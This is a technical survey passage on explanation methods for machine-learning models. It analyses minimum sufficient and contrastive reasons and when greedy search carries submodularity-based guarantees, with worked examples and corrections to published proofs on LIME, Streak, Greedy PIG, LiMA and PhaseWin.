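For strict sufficient reasons, trees do allow a guarantee on size. A set S is sufficient exactly when it rules out every leaf with the other answer. It rules out a leaf if the path to that leaf requires some feature in S to have a different value than it has in x. Finding a minimum strict reason is therefore a set cover problem, in which each feature covers the leaves it rules out. Forward greedy search, adding the feature that rules out the most remaining leaves at each step, uses at most H(m) times the minimum number of features, where m is the most leaves that any one feature rules out. For m = 100, the factor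 is 5.2.

Bounia (2024) gives the example of a tree that approves or refuses loans. One applicant has a permanent contract, is under 40, earns more than 35,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. Five leaves refuse the loan. The repaid loan rules out three of them, and the contract rules out the other two, so these two features are a minimum explanation. The same greedy search could instead start with the applicant's age, which also rules out three leaves, but it would then need three features.

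The tree does not test the repaid loan when it classifies this applicant. It approves the loan after testing contract, age and income. All three features are necessary within that path, so an explanation limited to the path has one more feature than the minimum.

Bounia (2025), in *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models*, accepts this limit and looks for the smallest strict reason within the path. Bounia proves that this problem is also NP-complete, and so is the corresponding problem for random forests, which combine many trees by majority vote. Bounia then treats the task as submodular optimization and gives a greedy algorithm with a guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm quickly found near-optimal explanations.

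## Neural networks and tree ensembles, one prediction against the whole model

Counting leaves gives exact scores for a single decision tree, but a neural network has no leaves, and a forest has too many combinations of them. Bassan and colleagues look for guarantees that cover these models too. They find that the sufficiency and contrastive scores are both monotone when averaged over inputs to describe the whole model. If the features are independent, the sufficiency score is also supermodular and the contrastive score is submodular. None of these properties hold in general when the scores describe one prediction, even if all inputs are equally likely.

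### The same model, locally and on average

A two-feature model shows the difference. Let f = x1 AND x2, where the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the sufficiency score of every feature set at each input, and the last row averages the scores over the four inputs.

| Input | No features | x1 | x2 | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
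| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.125 |

At (0, 1) the model outputs 0, as it does for three of the four inputs, so the empty set scores 0.75. Fixing x2 at 1 leaves two inputs, and the model outputs 0 for only one of them, so the score drops to 0.5. The local score is therefore not monotone. The sign of the interaction also depends on the input. It is negative at (0, 0), where either feature alone determines the output, and positive elsewhere.

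In larger models, both signs can occur at a single input, as with x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1).

In the average row, the score never falls, and the gains rise from 0.125 for the first feature to 0.25 for the second. The contrastive score of a set is 1 minus the sufficiency score of the remaining features. It is 0 for the empty set, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for either feature alone, and 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 for both, so the gains shrink from 0.25 to 0.125.

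(The local contrastive values that Bassan and colleagues print in their appendix leave out the "1 −", which makes it look as if changing no features always changes the prediction. The corrected values still support their claim that the local score has none of the three properties.)

### Why averaging helps

The proofs become short once we rewrite the global score. Put all inputs that share their values on S into one group. If the model gives class j to a share p_j of a group, then two inputs drawn independently from that group get the same class with probability Σ p_j². The global sufficiency score is the average of this probability over the groups:

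v_suff(S) = average over groups of Σ_j p_j².

Fixing another feature t splits each group into smaller ones, and the old p_j is the weighted average of the new ones. Since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the score can't fall. For two classes and a binary feature t, the gain is the average over groups of

2 · Pr(t = 1) · Pr(t = 0) · d²,

where d is the difference that t makes to the probability of output 1. In the AND example, x1 raises this probability from 0 to 1/2, so its gain is 2 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/8. Nothing in this argument requires independent features, so the global score is monotone for any model and any distribution.

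Supermodularity follows from the same inequality. While another feature i is free, d is an average over the values of i. Once we fix i, each value has its own d, and we square before averaging, which cannot decrease the result. In the AND example, x1 makes a difference of 0 when x2 = 0 and of 1 when x2 = 1. Averaging before squaring gives 1/4, while squaring before averaging gives 1/2. Fixing x2 therefore doubles the gain of x1, from 1/8 to 1/4.

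This second step does need independence, because the probability of t = 1 must not depend on i. Bassan and colleagues give a counterexample with f = x1, where (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Fixing x2 alone raises the score from 0.52 to 0.60, because x2 carries information about x1, but fixing it after x1 adds nothing. They conclude that independence is necessary, but the example shows only that correlation can break supermodularity. A slight correlation in the AND example would leave the interaction positive.

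### Backward search on the whole model

Because the global scores are monotone, backward greedy search always ends at a subset-minimal explanation. With 100 features it computes at most 5,050 scores, so the method is fast whenever each score is. Bassan and colleagues give two such cases:

- For a decision tree with independent features, the score is a sum over pairs of leaves with the same class.
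- For any model, if the distribution is a fixed dataset, it is enough to compare the predictions of rows that agree on S.

The second case covers neural networks of any size because the score depends only on the predicted class of each row. So two networks that agree on every row get the same explanation, even if they differ on other inputs.

A strict global sufficient reason must contain every feature that can ever affect the output, so only one is subset-minimal, and backward search finds it. When δ is below 1, there can be many subset-minimal reasons. Bassan and colleagues show that a majority vote over n binary features can have on the order of 2^n/√n of them, and with 21 features there are 352,716. They all have the same size by symmetry, so in this example it doesn't matter which one the search finds.

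It can matter a lot in other models. Suppose a model outputs both the parity of five fair binary features and the value of a sixth feature b, which is 1 with probability 0.6, giving four classes. All six features are independent, and the target is 0.5. If b is free, two random values of b match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If any of the other five is free, the parities match with probability 0.5. Backward search therefore frees b first. Freeing any other feature would then lower the score to 0.26, so the search stops with five features fixed, although fixing b alone scores 0.5. Adding more parity features can make this gap as large as we like.

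### Forward search on the whole model

With independent features, the global contrastive score is monotone and submodular, so Wolsey's theorem applies to forward greedy search. Bassan and colleagues state the resulting approximation factor as the logarithm of the ratio of the score of all features together to the smallest score of any single feature. They conclude that this factor grows at most logarithmically with the dataset size.

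That ratio differs from the one in Wolsey's bound, which, as Bilmes also gives it, divides by the shortfall that remained before the last pick. This shortfall can be far smaller than any single-feature score. Suppose we add 100,000 elements that belong to every set to the earlier set cover instance, where greedy search uses ten sets instead of two. Greedy search still makes the same ten picks, but the logarithm of the first ratio falls to 0.02, so a bound based on it fails. A version of the conclusion still holds if we allow a small tolerance. With R rows, k* · ln R picks, rounded up, bring the score to within 1/R of the target. For 1,000 rows, that is about seven times the minimum.

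The score for sufficient reasons has increasing returns, so Bassan and colleagues add a term 1/(1 − κ) to their bound, where κ should be the supermodular curvature. They take this bound from a 2021 paper by Shi, Yang and Wang on covering problems with non-submodular scores. However, they print the formula for submodular curvature, which gives κ = 1 − 0.25/0.125 = −1 in the AND example and an added term of 1/2. With that formula, the term would be at most 1 for any supermodular score, which would make strong interactions harmless. Bai and Bilmes's formula for supermodular curvature, which *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) generalizes, gives κ = 0.5 and a term of 2 in the same example.

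Correcting the formula also exposes a gap in the proof. To show that the term stays finite, Bassan and colleagues first remove redundant features, assuming that a feature is redundant if it gives no gain on its own. Parity is a counterexample, since in the earlier example of x1 XOR x2 neither feature gives any gain alone, but both are needed. Every input has the same scores, so averaging over inputs changes nothing, the curvature is 1, and forward search has no guarantee. The contrastive score of the same model is easy to handle, because redrawing x1 alone flips the output half the time, as often as redrawing both features does.

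### Independent features in a real dataset

The forward guarantees assume that the features are independent and that the distribution is a dataset. These assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because if the features in a dataset are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur in it. With n features that each take at least two values, the dataset needs at least 2^n rows, which is more than a million for 20 features.

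A dataset that large makes the guarantee almost pointless. It has at least as many rows as there are feature sets, so trying every set finds the exact minimum in time polynomial in the size of the dataset. Even returning all n features satisfies the theorem, because n is at most log2 R, which puts the full set within a logarithmic factor of any nonempty minimum explanation.

Real datasets usually have correlated features and far fewer rows. The monotonicity result still applies to them, but the forward guarantees don't. Suppose f = x1 and x2 is always a copy of x1. No two rows agree on x2 and differ on x1, so {x1} has a contrastive score of 0. {x2} also scores 0, while both together score 1/2 if the two classes are equally common. Single-feature scores therefore don't guide forward search for a contrastive reason, just as they didn't for the sufficiency score of parity.

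Bassan and colleagues also claim a matching limit for datasets with correlated features, that no fast algorithm can do much better than the logarithm of the dataset size. They try to prove it by encoding set cover, with one feature per element and one pair of rows per set. In this construction, however, a pair adds to the score only when the explanation contains every element of its set. The task is then to find the fewest elements that fully contain a given number of sets, which is a different problem from set cover. Finding the minimum is still NP-hard, because if each set is a pair of people who know each other, the problem includes the search for a group who all know one another, but the claimed logarithmic limit does not follow.

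Continuous features can each look sufficient on their own under conditional sampling, and they also distort contrastive reasons. If no two of 1,000 customers have the same income, any set that leaves income out has a contrastive score of 0. Every contrastive reason must therefore include every column whose values are all different. Rounding the values into bands helps only for small sets. With four equally common, independent bands per feature, the bands of six features uniquely identify about 78 percent of 1,000 rows.

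One way around this is to draw each missing feature separately from its own column of the data and run the model on the resulting combinations. This makes the features independent, so the results on supermodularity and submodularity apply. But the scores become estimates, and some of the combinations may be impossible.

Filling all the gaps from one other row keeps that row's values together, but the score is no longer even monotone. Suppose x1 and x2 always match in the data and the model outputs x1 XOR x2, which is 0 for every row. The empty set scores 1 because the replacement is a complete row. If 0 and 1 are equally common, keeping only x1 produces a mismatched pair half the time, so the score drops to 1/2.

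### Why single predictions are harder

Even a subset-minimal explanation can be hard to find for a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues prove this with a dataset whose only row is all zeros, so missing features are set to 0. They start with a logical formula that is false when all its variables are true, and build a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every input is 1. The input to explain is all ones.

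1. Keeping every feature preserves the output 1.
2. Keeping fewer features preserves it only if the resulting mix of ones and zeros makes the formula true.
3. A subset-minimal explanation therefore has fewer than n features exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so finding one solves SAT.

A similar construction works for tree ensembles. If the network computes the formula alone, a contrastive reason exists only if the formula can be made true. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a contrastive reason within any factor of the minimum, because it would also have to decide whether one exists.

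Bassan and colleagues claim the same for sufficient reasons, but the full feature set is always a sufficient reason and is at most n times as large as the smallest one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* gives a more precise result for ReLU networks. In the table, ε can be any positive number.

| Values of the missing features | Finding a minimum sufficient reason | Factor that is still hard to guarantee |
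|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline | NP-complete | n^(1−ε) |
| Anything within a set distance of the input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | n^(1/2−ε) |
| Random draws from a distribution | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−ε) |

With a baseline, checking one candidate set takes a single run of the model. The problems in the other two rows are probably harder, because checking a candidate requires either ruling out every counterexample or estimating how many there are. A factor of n^(1−ε) is close to the factor of n from returning every feature, so in the worst case no fast method does much better than returning them all.

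These results cover the worst case, so heuristics may still work well on ordinary networks. The same paper also describes networks trained to output an explanation with each prediction. During training, the network runs a second time with all features outside the explanation masked, and the loss penalizes both a changed prediction and a large explanation. This avoids the search but doesn't guarantee that the explanation is sufficient or near-minimal.

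The contrast between one prediction and the whole model is also less sharp than it looks, because the two sets of results use different methods to fill in missing features. The hardness proofs for single predictions take the missing values from a row that may disagree with the input on every feature, while the fast algorithms for whole models use only rows that agree with the input on S.

Under this matching rule, a strict sufficient reason for a single prediction from the dataset has to rule out every row with a different predicted class. Each feature rules out the rows that differ from the input on it, so finding the smallest reason is again a set cover problem. Forward greedy search repeatedly adds the feature that rules out the most remaining rows. For a dataset of 10,000 rows, it finds a reason at most 9.8 times as large as the smallest one. That reason is sufficient only among those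 rows, and the network may behave differently on other inputs.

### When one decision is under investigation

A guarantee for the whole model is an average over inputs, so it guarantees little about any particular decision. In the AND example with a target of 0.7, {x2} is a global sufficient reason because its average score is 0.75. But for the decision at (0, 1), fixing x2 preserves the output only half the time. A feature set with an average score of 0.95 can score 0.5 or less on as many as 10 percent of inputs.

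The problem is worst for rare outcomes, which are often the ones people want explained. Suppose a fraud detector flags 1 percent of payments. Two random payments get the same decision with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so for a target of 0.95 the minimum global explanation is the empty set. But for a flagged payment, the empty set preserves the decision with probability 0.01.

Raising the target helps with flagged payments as a group. If a two-class model flags a share q of inputs, an average score of t among the flagged ones corresponds exactly to a global target of

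1 − 2q(1 − t).

The detector's global explanation therefore needs a target of 0.998 to reach an average of 0.9 among flagged payments. Backward search remains subset-minimal at this target because the score for the flagged group is the global score on a different scale. But 0.9 is an average, and the detector may have flagged the payment in question for an unusual reason.

An investigator can test whether a global explanation also explains a particular decision by computing its local score for that decision. If the score reaches the target, the set explains the decision, although a much smaller set might too.

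## Weak submodularity, proved for regression and assumed for neural networks

Forward greedy search would have a useful guarantee on the size of its explanation for a single prediction if the score were monotone and its submodularity ratio γ were well above zero. Researchers have proved lower bounds on γ for regression, where the score measures how well a model fits after training on the chosen features. Some explanation methods for neural networks build on these results, but most of these methods use a different kind of score.

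### How correlated features lower γ

Das and Kempe define v(S) as R², the share of a target's variance explained by the best linear combination of the features in S. They scale every feature to variance 1 and prove that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the features can have when the squared weights sum to 1.

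For two features with a correlation ρ of zero or more, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. It corresponds to the difference between the features, x1 − x2, which varies little because they move together. If the target is this difference, each feature alone explains (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so γ = 1 − ρ.

| Correlation ρ | R² of each feature alone | R² of both | γ | Guaranteed share of the best R² |
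|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.393 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

If the target is x1 + x2 instead, correlation does not lower γ. At ρ = 0.9, each feature alone explains 95 percent of the target's variance and the second adds the remaining 5, so returns diminish and γ = 1. A low eigenvalue makes a low γ possible, but γ is low only if the target depends on the combination of features that barely varies.

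Adding a third feature is enough to make forward search pick a poor pair. Let the target be x1 − x2 again, with ρ = 0.9, and let x3 be a noisy copy of the target with a correlation of 0.3. Alone, x3 explains 9 percent of the variance and x1 and x2 explain 5 percent each, so forward search picks x3 first. Its second pick raises R² to only 0.13, while x1 and x2 together would give 1. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.09, which guarantees about 0.09 of the best score, not far below the 0.13 that forward search reaches.

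The proof compares the sum of the features' separate gains, bᵀb, with their joint gain, bᵀC⁻¹b, where b lists the correlations between the features and the target, and C is the covariance matrix. The joint gain is at most bᵀb divided by the smallest eigenvalue of C. Once some features are in the set, the same argument applies to the part of each remaining feature that the chosen ones do not predict. Das and Kempe show that replacing the remaining features with these parts never lowers the smallest eigenvalue.

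They also measured how far greedy search was from the optimum, which few papers on explanations do. They predicted house prices in Boston from 15 features and life expectancy in 65 countries from 29 indicators, and also used a synthetic dataset with 29 features. For every size from two to eight, they found the best set by exhaustive search, which requires checking about 4.3 million sets to choose eight of 29 features. Forward search was optimal or nearly so on all three datasets. On the two real ones, γ was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees at most a third of the best score, but on average it was almost five times the smallest eigenvalue. When they ignored groups of features that would add less than 20 percent to the current score, γ rose to 0.8 or more.

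A single ranking of the features did worse than forward search in these experiments, and it also has a weaker guarantee. For five features with pairwise correlations of 0.6, the theorems guarantee that forward search reaches at least 33 percent of the best R² and that the single ranking reaches at least 12 percent.

The eigenvalue bound holds for R² but not for every measure of fit. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which is about choosing which feature to measure next, gives the example Y = x1 + x2 + noise, where x1, x2 and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. R² is 1/3 for each feature and 2/3 for both, so it is modular. The mutual information with Y, which here equals −½ ln(1 − R²), has increasing returns, because it rises by 0.20 with the first feature and by another 0.35 with the second. Its γ is 0.74, which is below the smallest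 eigenvalue of 1, even though the features are uncorrelated.

### Likelihoods, and why refitting matters

Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extend the bound to other models that people fit by maximizing a likelihood, such as logistic regression. Here v(S) is the highest log-likelihood that a model can reach with the features in S, minus its log-likelihood with none. They assume that the log-likelihood curves downward by at least m and at most M as the coefficients change, and they require this only for models that use few features. Then γ ≥ m/M, for the following reasons:

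1. Fit the model on a set A, and let g_j be the slope of the log-likelihood in the coefficient of an unused feature j.
2. Since the curvature is at least m, adding a whole group B gains at most the sum of g_j² over B, divided by 2m.
3. Since the curvature is at most M, adding feature j alone gains at least g_j²/(2M).
4. The separate gains therefore add up to at least m/M times the joint gain.

In logistic regression, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. With uncorrelated, standardized features and probabilities that stay between 0.1 and 0.9, m/M is at least 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If the probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.99, the bound falls to 0.04, so greedy selection has almost no guarantee when the model is very confident.

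Picking more than k features raises the guaranteed share, but only up to a point. Elenberg and colleagues point out that γ must then hold for the larger set and can shrink as that set grows, so the share need not approach 1. This also weakens the earlier bound on size, which assumes a single γ for the whole search.

Both theorems rely on refitting the coefficients whenever the set changes. Refitting makes the score monotone, since the new fit can always give an added feature a coefficient of zero. Most explanation methods instead keep the trained model fixed and replace the missing features. Suppose a fixed model computes x1 − x2 exactly, ρ is 0.9, and we replace x2 with its average of 0. The model then predicts x1, and its squared error is five times the variance of the target, so R² is −4. Refitting would reduce the coefficient of x1 to 0.1 and give an R² of 0.05. For the fixed model, the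 scores are 0 with no features, −4 with either one and 1 with both, so γ is −8 and even a linear model can lose the guarantee when its coefficients stay fixed.

Refitting also explains why weak submodularity can be proved for one neural network task, pruning neurons. *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) chooses which neurons of a layer to keep, then adjusts the next layer's weights so that the kept neurons reproduce that next layer's original input as closely as possible. The score is a sum of linear regressions, so it is weakly submodular. The lower bound on γ is NP-hard to compute.

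### What the guarantee covers in LIME

LIME, the surrogate method mentioned earlier, does fit a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch off random groups of parts and run the network on each altered input.
3. Give more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original.
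4. Choose K parts and fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which of them are on.

To choose the parts, Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero. The LIME software's documentation lists forward selection as another option. By default, the software uses forward selection for explanations of at most six features and otherwise ranks the features by their weights in a regression on all of them. Explanations of tabular data have ten features by default, so users who keep the default settings get the ranking.

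When LIME uses forward selection, Das and Kempe's theorem applies to the R² of its linear model. The features in this regression are the on-off switches that LIME sets, so a user can compute the smallest eigenvalue from the switches and the weights without running the network. Ribeiro and colleagues choose how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose the parts at random. Any two switches then have a correlation of about 1/3, because an input with many parts on probably includes both. Before weighting, the smallest eigenvalue is 2/3, so five greedily chosen parts reach at least 49 percent of the best R² for any five.

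That guarantee is reasonable, but it covers only the linear model. If the network computes the parity of two regions, for example, the unweighted R² is 0 for every set of switches, so any choice of regions counts as optimal. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a network that is highly non-linear near the input may have no faithful linear explanation. The software reports the fit's R², so a user can at least notice this case.

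A high R² does not show that the guarantee carries over to the neural network either, because the input that shows only the five chosen regions is far from the original and the fit gives it little weight. *The Query Channel* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, as a linear fit to masked inputs with different sampling and weights, so a guarantee for KernelSHAP would also cover only a linear model.

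### Streak and the flower classifier

In 2017, Elenberg and colleagues scored sets of image regions by the network's output, without the linear model. Their one-pass algorithm, Streak, keeps only a few features in memory. Given a target score τ and a limit of k features, its basic step adds a feature if the set has fewer than k features and the addition raises the score by at least τ/k. If the set fills up, its score is at least τ. Because nobody knows the right τ in advance, Streak runs many copies of this step with different values and returns the best result.

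If the score is monotone and weakly submodular and the features arrive in random order, Streak's expected score is at least

(1 − ε) · (γ/2) · (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2)))

times the best possible, where a smaller ε means more copies. This share doesn't depend on the number of features, but it is tiny. Even with ε close to 0, it is 1.6 percent at γ = 1 and 0.3 percent at γ = 0.5. Elenberg and colleagues call their bounds "nontrivial but somewhat loose".

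They also prove that no one-pass algorithm with little memory can guarantee any constant fraction of the best score if the features arrive in the worst possible order, even when γ is 0.5. Their example has k features of type u, k of type v and many useless ones. The score is the smaller of 2u + 1 and 2v, where u and v count the chosen features of each type, so the u features add nothing until a v feature is present. If the v features come last, the algorithm cannot distinguish the u features from the useless ones and will have discarded most u features before the first v feature arrives. With no u features left, it scores at most 1 out of a possible 2k. This limit does not affect image explanations, because 30 regions fit in memory and the user can choose their order.

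Elenberg and colleagues retrained Inception V3, an image classifier, to recognize five types of flower. They divided each picture into at most 30 superpixels and looked for the five that, shown alone, gave the highest probability of a given label. Streak was about ten times faster than LIME, mainly because LIME has to classify a large set of altered images. In the examples they show, Streak picked out the parts with the flower, while some versions of LIME did not.

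Elenberg and colleagues state that this score is neither monotone nor submodular in general. The theorem requires a monotone score with a positive γ, and they prove neither for the network, so the guarantee does not cover the experiment. Plausible-looking regions are also weak evidence that the greedy selection is near-optimal, because a classifier may rely on the background, and five regions that show the flower may not be the five with the highest score.

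An exhaustive search could have measured the gap directly. Thirty regions have 142,506 subsets of five, far fewer than the 4.3 million that Das and Kempe searched, but the paper's main experiments compare Streak only with versions of LIME. Each subset needs one run of the network, which according to the paper can take a few seconds. At three seconds per run, searching every subset for one picture would take five days, but at 100 images per second it would take 24 minutes. Measuring γ at each step of a greedy search, for groups of up to five regions, would take at most about 630,000 network runs. Ordinary forward search needs only 140 runs to choose five regions from 30, so even the speed advantage over LIME doesn't depend on streaming.

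### Greedy PIG and the missing measurements

*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) starts from integrated gradients, which scores each feature by averaging the network's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. The paper proves that these scores equal the first-round gains of forward search if the features do not interact, and that otherwise the two differ by at most half the largest total interaction of any feature with the others. One-pass rankings handle redundant features poorly, so the Greedy PIG method works in rounds, fixing the highest-scoring features at their real values and then recomputing the gradients for the rest.

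On 1,466 ImageNet pictures, the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the number of features kept was 0.85 for Greedy PIG, 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.44 for the best of the other methods. Greedy PIG and integrated gradients both used 2,000 gradient steps, Greedy PIG in 100 rounds of 20 and integrated gradients in one round, so the improvement over integrated gradients came from rescoring and not from extra steps.

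Axiotis and colleagues define the quality of a ranking as the score of its top k features divided by the best score of any k features. The theorems bound this ratio, but they report only the scores in their experiments. Finding the best score by exhaustive search is infeasible with 150,528 pixel values per image. They observe that when the network is uncertain about an image, a few features can make it much more confident than the whole image does, so the score is not monotone. They mention the guarantee for weakly submodular scores, but call choosing realistic assumptions a major open problem and leave it to future work.

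As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of γ for explanations of a neural network's predictions. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) relies on "approximate diminishing-return structure" in image classifiers, while *PhaseWin* (2026) argues that a global submodular guarantee cannot explain why greedy search works well on images. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searches all combinations of k image patches for sufficient ones, but only after an attention map has narrowed the patches to the most relevant, so it would miss a smaller explanation that includes a discarded patch.

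Two papers have estimated γ for other selection problems. *KITE* (2025), which chooses examples to put in a language model's prompt, found values mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, with a low of 0.395. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) found values from −6.28 to 0.99 for choosing training data, and γ rose as the least valuable data points were removed. Its greedy search still scored well above 100,000 random subsets, but that comparison does not show how close the search came to the optimum.

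KITE estimates γ as the lowest ratio in a random sample, and treats a value of 0.4 as still guaranteeing about a third of the best score. But a sample can miss the lowest ratio, so this estimate gives only an upper bound on γ, while the guarantee needs a lower bound.

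## Choosing image regions with a score that was called submodular

Nobody seems to have proved a useful lower bound on γ for image classifiers, but one line of papers made the stronger claim that their score for image regions is submodular. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stated this as a lemma and concluded that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score. Later papers reused the score, but in 2026 *PhaseWin* proved that the score's central part cannot be submodular except in a degenerate case.

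### The lemma and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues cut an image into patches and group them into regions with the help of an existing attribution map. The highest-ranked patches form the first region, the next ones the second, and so on. Greedy search then puts the regions in order. The score of a set S is the sum of four terms:

- Consistency is the similarity between the network's features for S alone, with everything else blacked out, and a target, such as the features of the full image.
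- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the image without S.
- Confidence is the certainty of a second network, trained to report its own uncertainty, when it sees only S.
- Effectiveness adds up, over the regions in S, the distance from each region's features to those of the most similar other region in S.

According to the lemma, this sum is submodular if the added region is "contributing to model interpretation". In the proofs, this means that the region raises the score, which gives monotonicity but not diminishing returns. For diminishing returns, the proof also assumes that each region is small, a condition missing from the lemma. A small region changes consistency, collaboration and confidence only slightly, so the proof treats its gains in a small set and in a larger one as equal. But submodularity depends on which gain is larger, which their small size doesn't determine,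 and the same argument would also show that these three terms are supermodular.

Effectiveness is the only term for which the proof derives diminishing returns, and that step is wrong. Suppose three regions have identical features and a fourth is at distance 1 from them. A set containing one of the three and the fourth scores 1 + 1 = 2. Adding a second copy lowers the score to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and adding the third leaves it at 1. A copy therefore adds −1 to the smaller set and 0 to the larger one, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Excluding copies as regions that don't contribute would avoid this counterexample, but the search in the experiments ranks every region.

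A 2025 follow-up by Chen, Liang and colleagues, also called *Less is More*, introduced LiMA, which works on superpixels or other segments and needs no attribution map. LiMA builds the ranking from both ends. Each round adds the best region to the front and one of the regions with the smallest gains to the back, which makes it 1.6 times faster than ordinary greedy search. The paper repeats the lemma under the same assumption. It gives consistency a weight of 20, collaboration 5, confidence 0.05 and effectiveness 0.01, so the one term that was supposed to have diminishing returns has little effect on the score.

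The LiMA experiments also conflict with the lemma's assumptions. They measured how often adding a single region changed the network's response by more than 0.5. Jumps of this size were more common in larger models with more pretraining data, and drops of this size were more common in misclassified images. A region that causes a jump is not small in the sense the proof requires, and one that causes a drop does not contribute. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, which shares authors with both papers, reuses three of the four terms but no longer assumes strict submodularity or relies on a formal guarantee.

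### Why the two-sided score cannot be submodular

Let V be the set of all regions, and let G(S) be the network's response when only S is visible, such as the probability of a class. *PhaseWin* studies the two-sided score

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V without S).

It rewards a set both for producing the response by itself and for being necessary to it. If we add the scores of a set and its complement, everything cancels except the constant:

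F(S) + F(V without S) = 2·G(V).

The theorem is that if F is submodular, it must be modular. The paper proves this with unions and intersections of sets, but the pairwise interactions from earlier give a shorter proof:

1. Take two regions i and j and a set S that contains neither. Let T be the set of all regions outside S + i + j. The complements of S + i + j, S + i, S + j and S are then T, T + j, T + i and T + i + j.
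2. In the interaction of i and j in the context S, replace each score by 2·G(V) minus the score of the complement. The constants cancel, which leaves
 F(S + i + j) − F(S + i) − F(S + j) + F(S) = −[ F(T + i + j) − F(T + i) − F(T + j) + F(T) ].
 The interaction in the context S is therefore the exact negative of the interaction in the context T.
3. If F is submodular, no interaction is positive. None can be negative either, because its counterpart would then be positive. Every interaction is zero, so F is modular.

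The same steps show that if F is supermodular, it must also be modular. For F to be modular, every pair of regions would have to interact in G exactly as strongly in context S as in context T, and there is no reason to expect that of a trained network.

The complement identity also implies that a region raises F by the same amount whether it is added first or last. Curvature compares these two gains, so it is zero for every network. For a submodular or supermodular score, zero curvature guarantees that greedy search finds the best set of every size. That guarantee does not apply to F, so anyone who uses curvature as a quick check would be misled.

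The theorem applies to fewer published scores than *PhaseWin* suggests:

- The search in the PhaseWin experiments uses exactly this form, apart from a constant. According to the paper, so does VPS, a method for explaining object detectors.
- The 2024 score contains this form, because consistency and collaboration have equal weights, but it also includes confidence and effectiveness.
- LiMA gives the two halves different weights, so the scores of a set and its complement no longer add up to a constant.

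Similar algebra gives almost the same result for LiMA. If we ignore its two terms with tiny weights, the score can be submodular only if G is submodular and each interaction in G is between a quarter and four times as strong as its counterpart in the complementary context.

### What greedy search on this score finds

Although F is not submodular, it can help the search find features that count only together. In the earlier trigger example, forward search on G takes all nine weak features and misses a and b, the two parts of the trigger. Under F, adding a in the first round raises the score by 1.0, because removing a from the full set destroys the joint effect, while adding a weak feature raises it by only 0.2. The search therefore picks a and b first. With a three-part trigger, the search takes one part and then turns to the weak features, because adding either of the other two parts alone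 doesn't raise the score.

The disadvantage is that F rewards duplicates. Suppose c and d carry the same evidence, so G gains 0.7 from either one or from both together, while e adds 0.3. For a target of 0.9, c and e are enough, and forward search on G finds them. But adding c or d raises F by 0.7, and adding e raises it by 0.6, whatever else is in the set. Greedy search on F therefore takes c, then d, and must still add e to reach the target. It maximizes F, which is modular here, yet the explanation has three features instead of two.

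In the worst case, F contains no information about G. *PhaseWin* gives the example of n points in a row, where G(S) counts the neighboring pairs with exactly one member in S. This G is submodular, though not monotone. G has the same value for a set and its complement, and G(V) is 0, so F is 0 for every set and greedy search can return any order. If it adds the points from left to right, G never exceeds 1, while choosing every other point gives n − 1. No image classifier computes this function, but the example shows that a guarantee for F does not provide one for G without a further assumption that connects them.

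### A test based on the greedy curve

When greedy search maximizes a submodular score, the gain never rises from one step to the next. The region chosen second adds no more at the second step than it would have added at the first, because the score is submodular. At the first step, it would have added no more than the region the search chose. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of steps, so a single rising gain proves that the score is not submodular. Gains that never rise don't prove that the score is submodular, because they cover only the sets along one path.

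*PhaseWin* shows such curves for two object detectors on one image. Grounding DINO's curve flattens as regions are added, with some local exceptions. Florence-2's curve bends upward, which the paper attributes to regions that work mainly in combination.

The test is valid only if the search and the curve use the same score, but the paper's greedy searches maximize F, while the published curves show the response G. In the example with c, d and e, G is submodular, yet adding them in that order raises it by 0.7, 0 and 0.3. A local rise like those in Grounding DINO's curve could therefore occur even if G were submodular.

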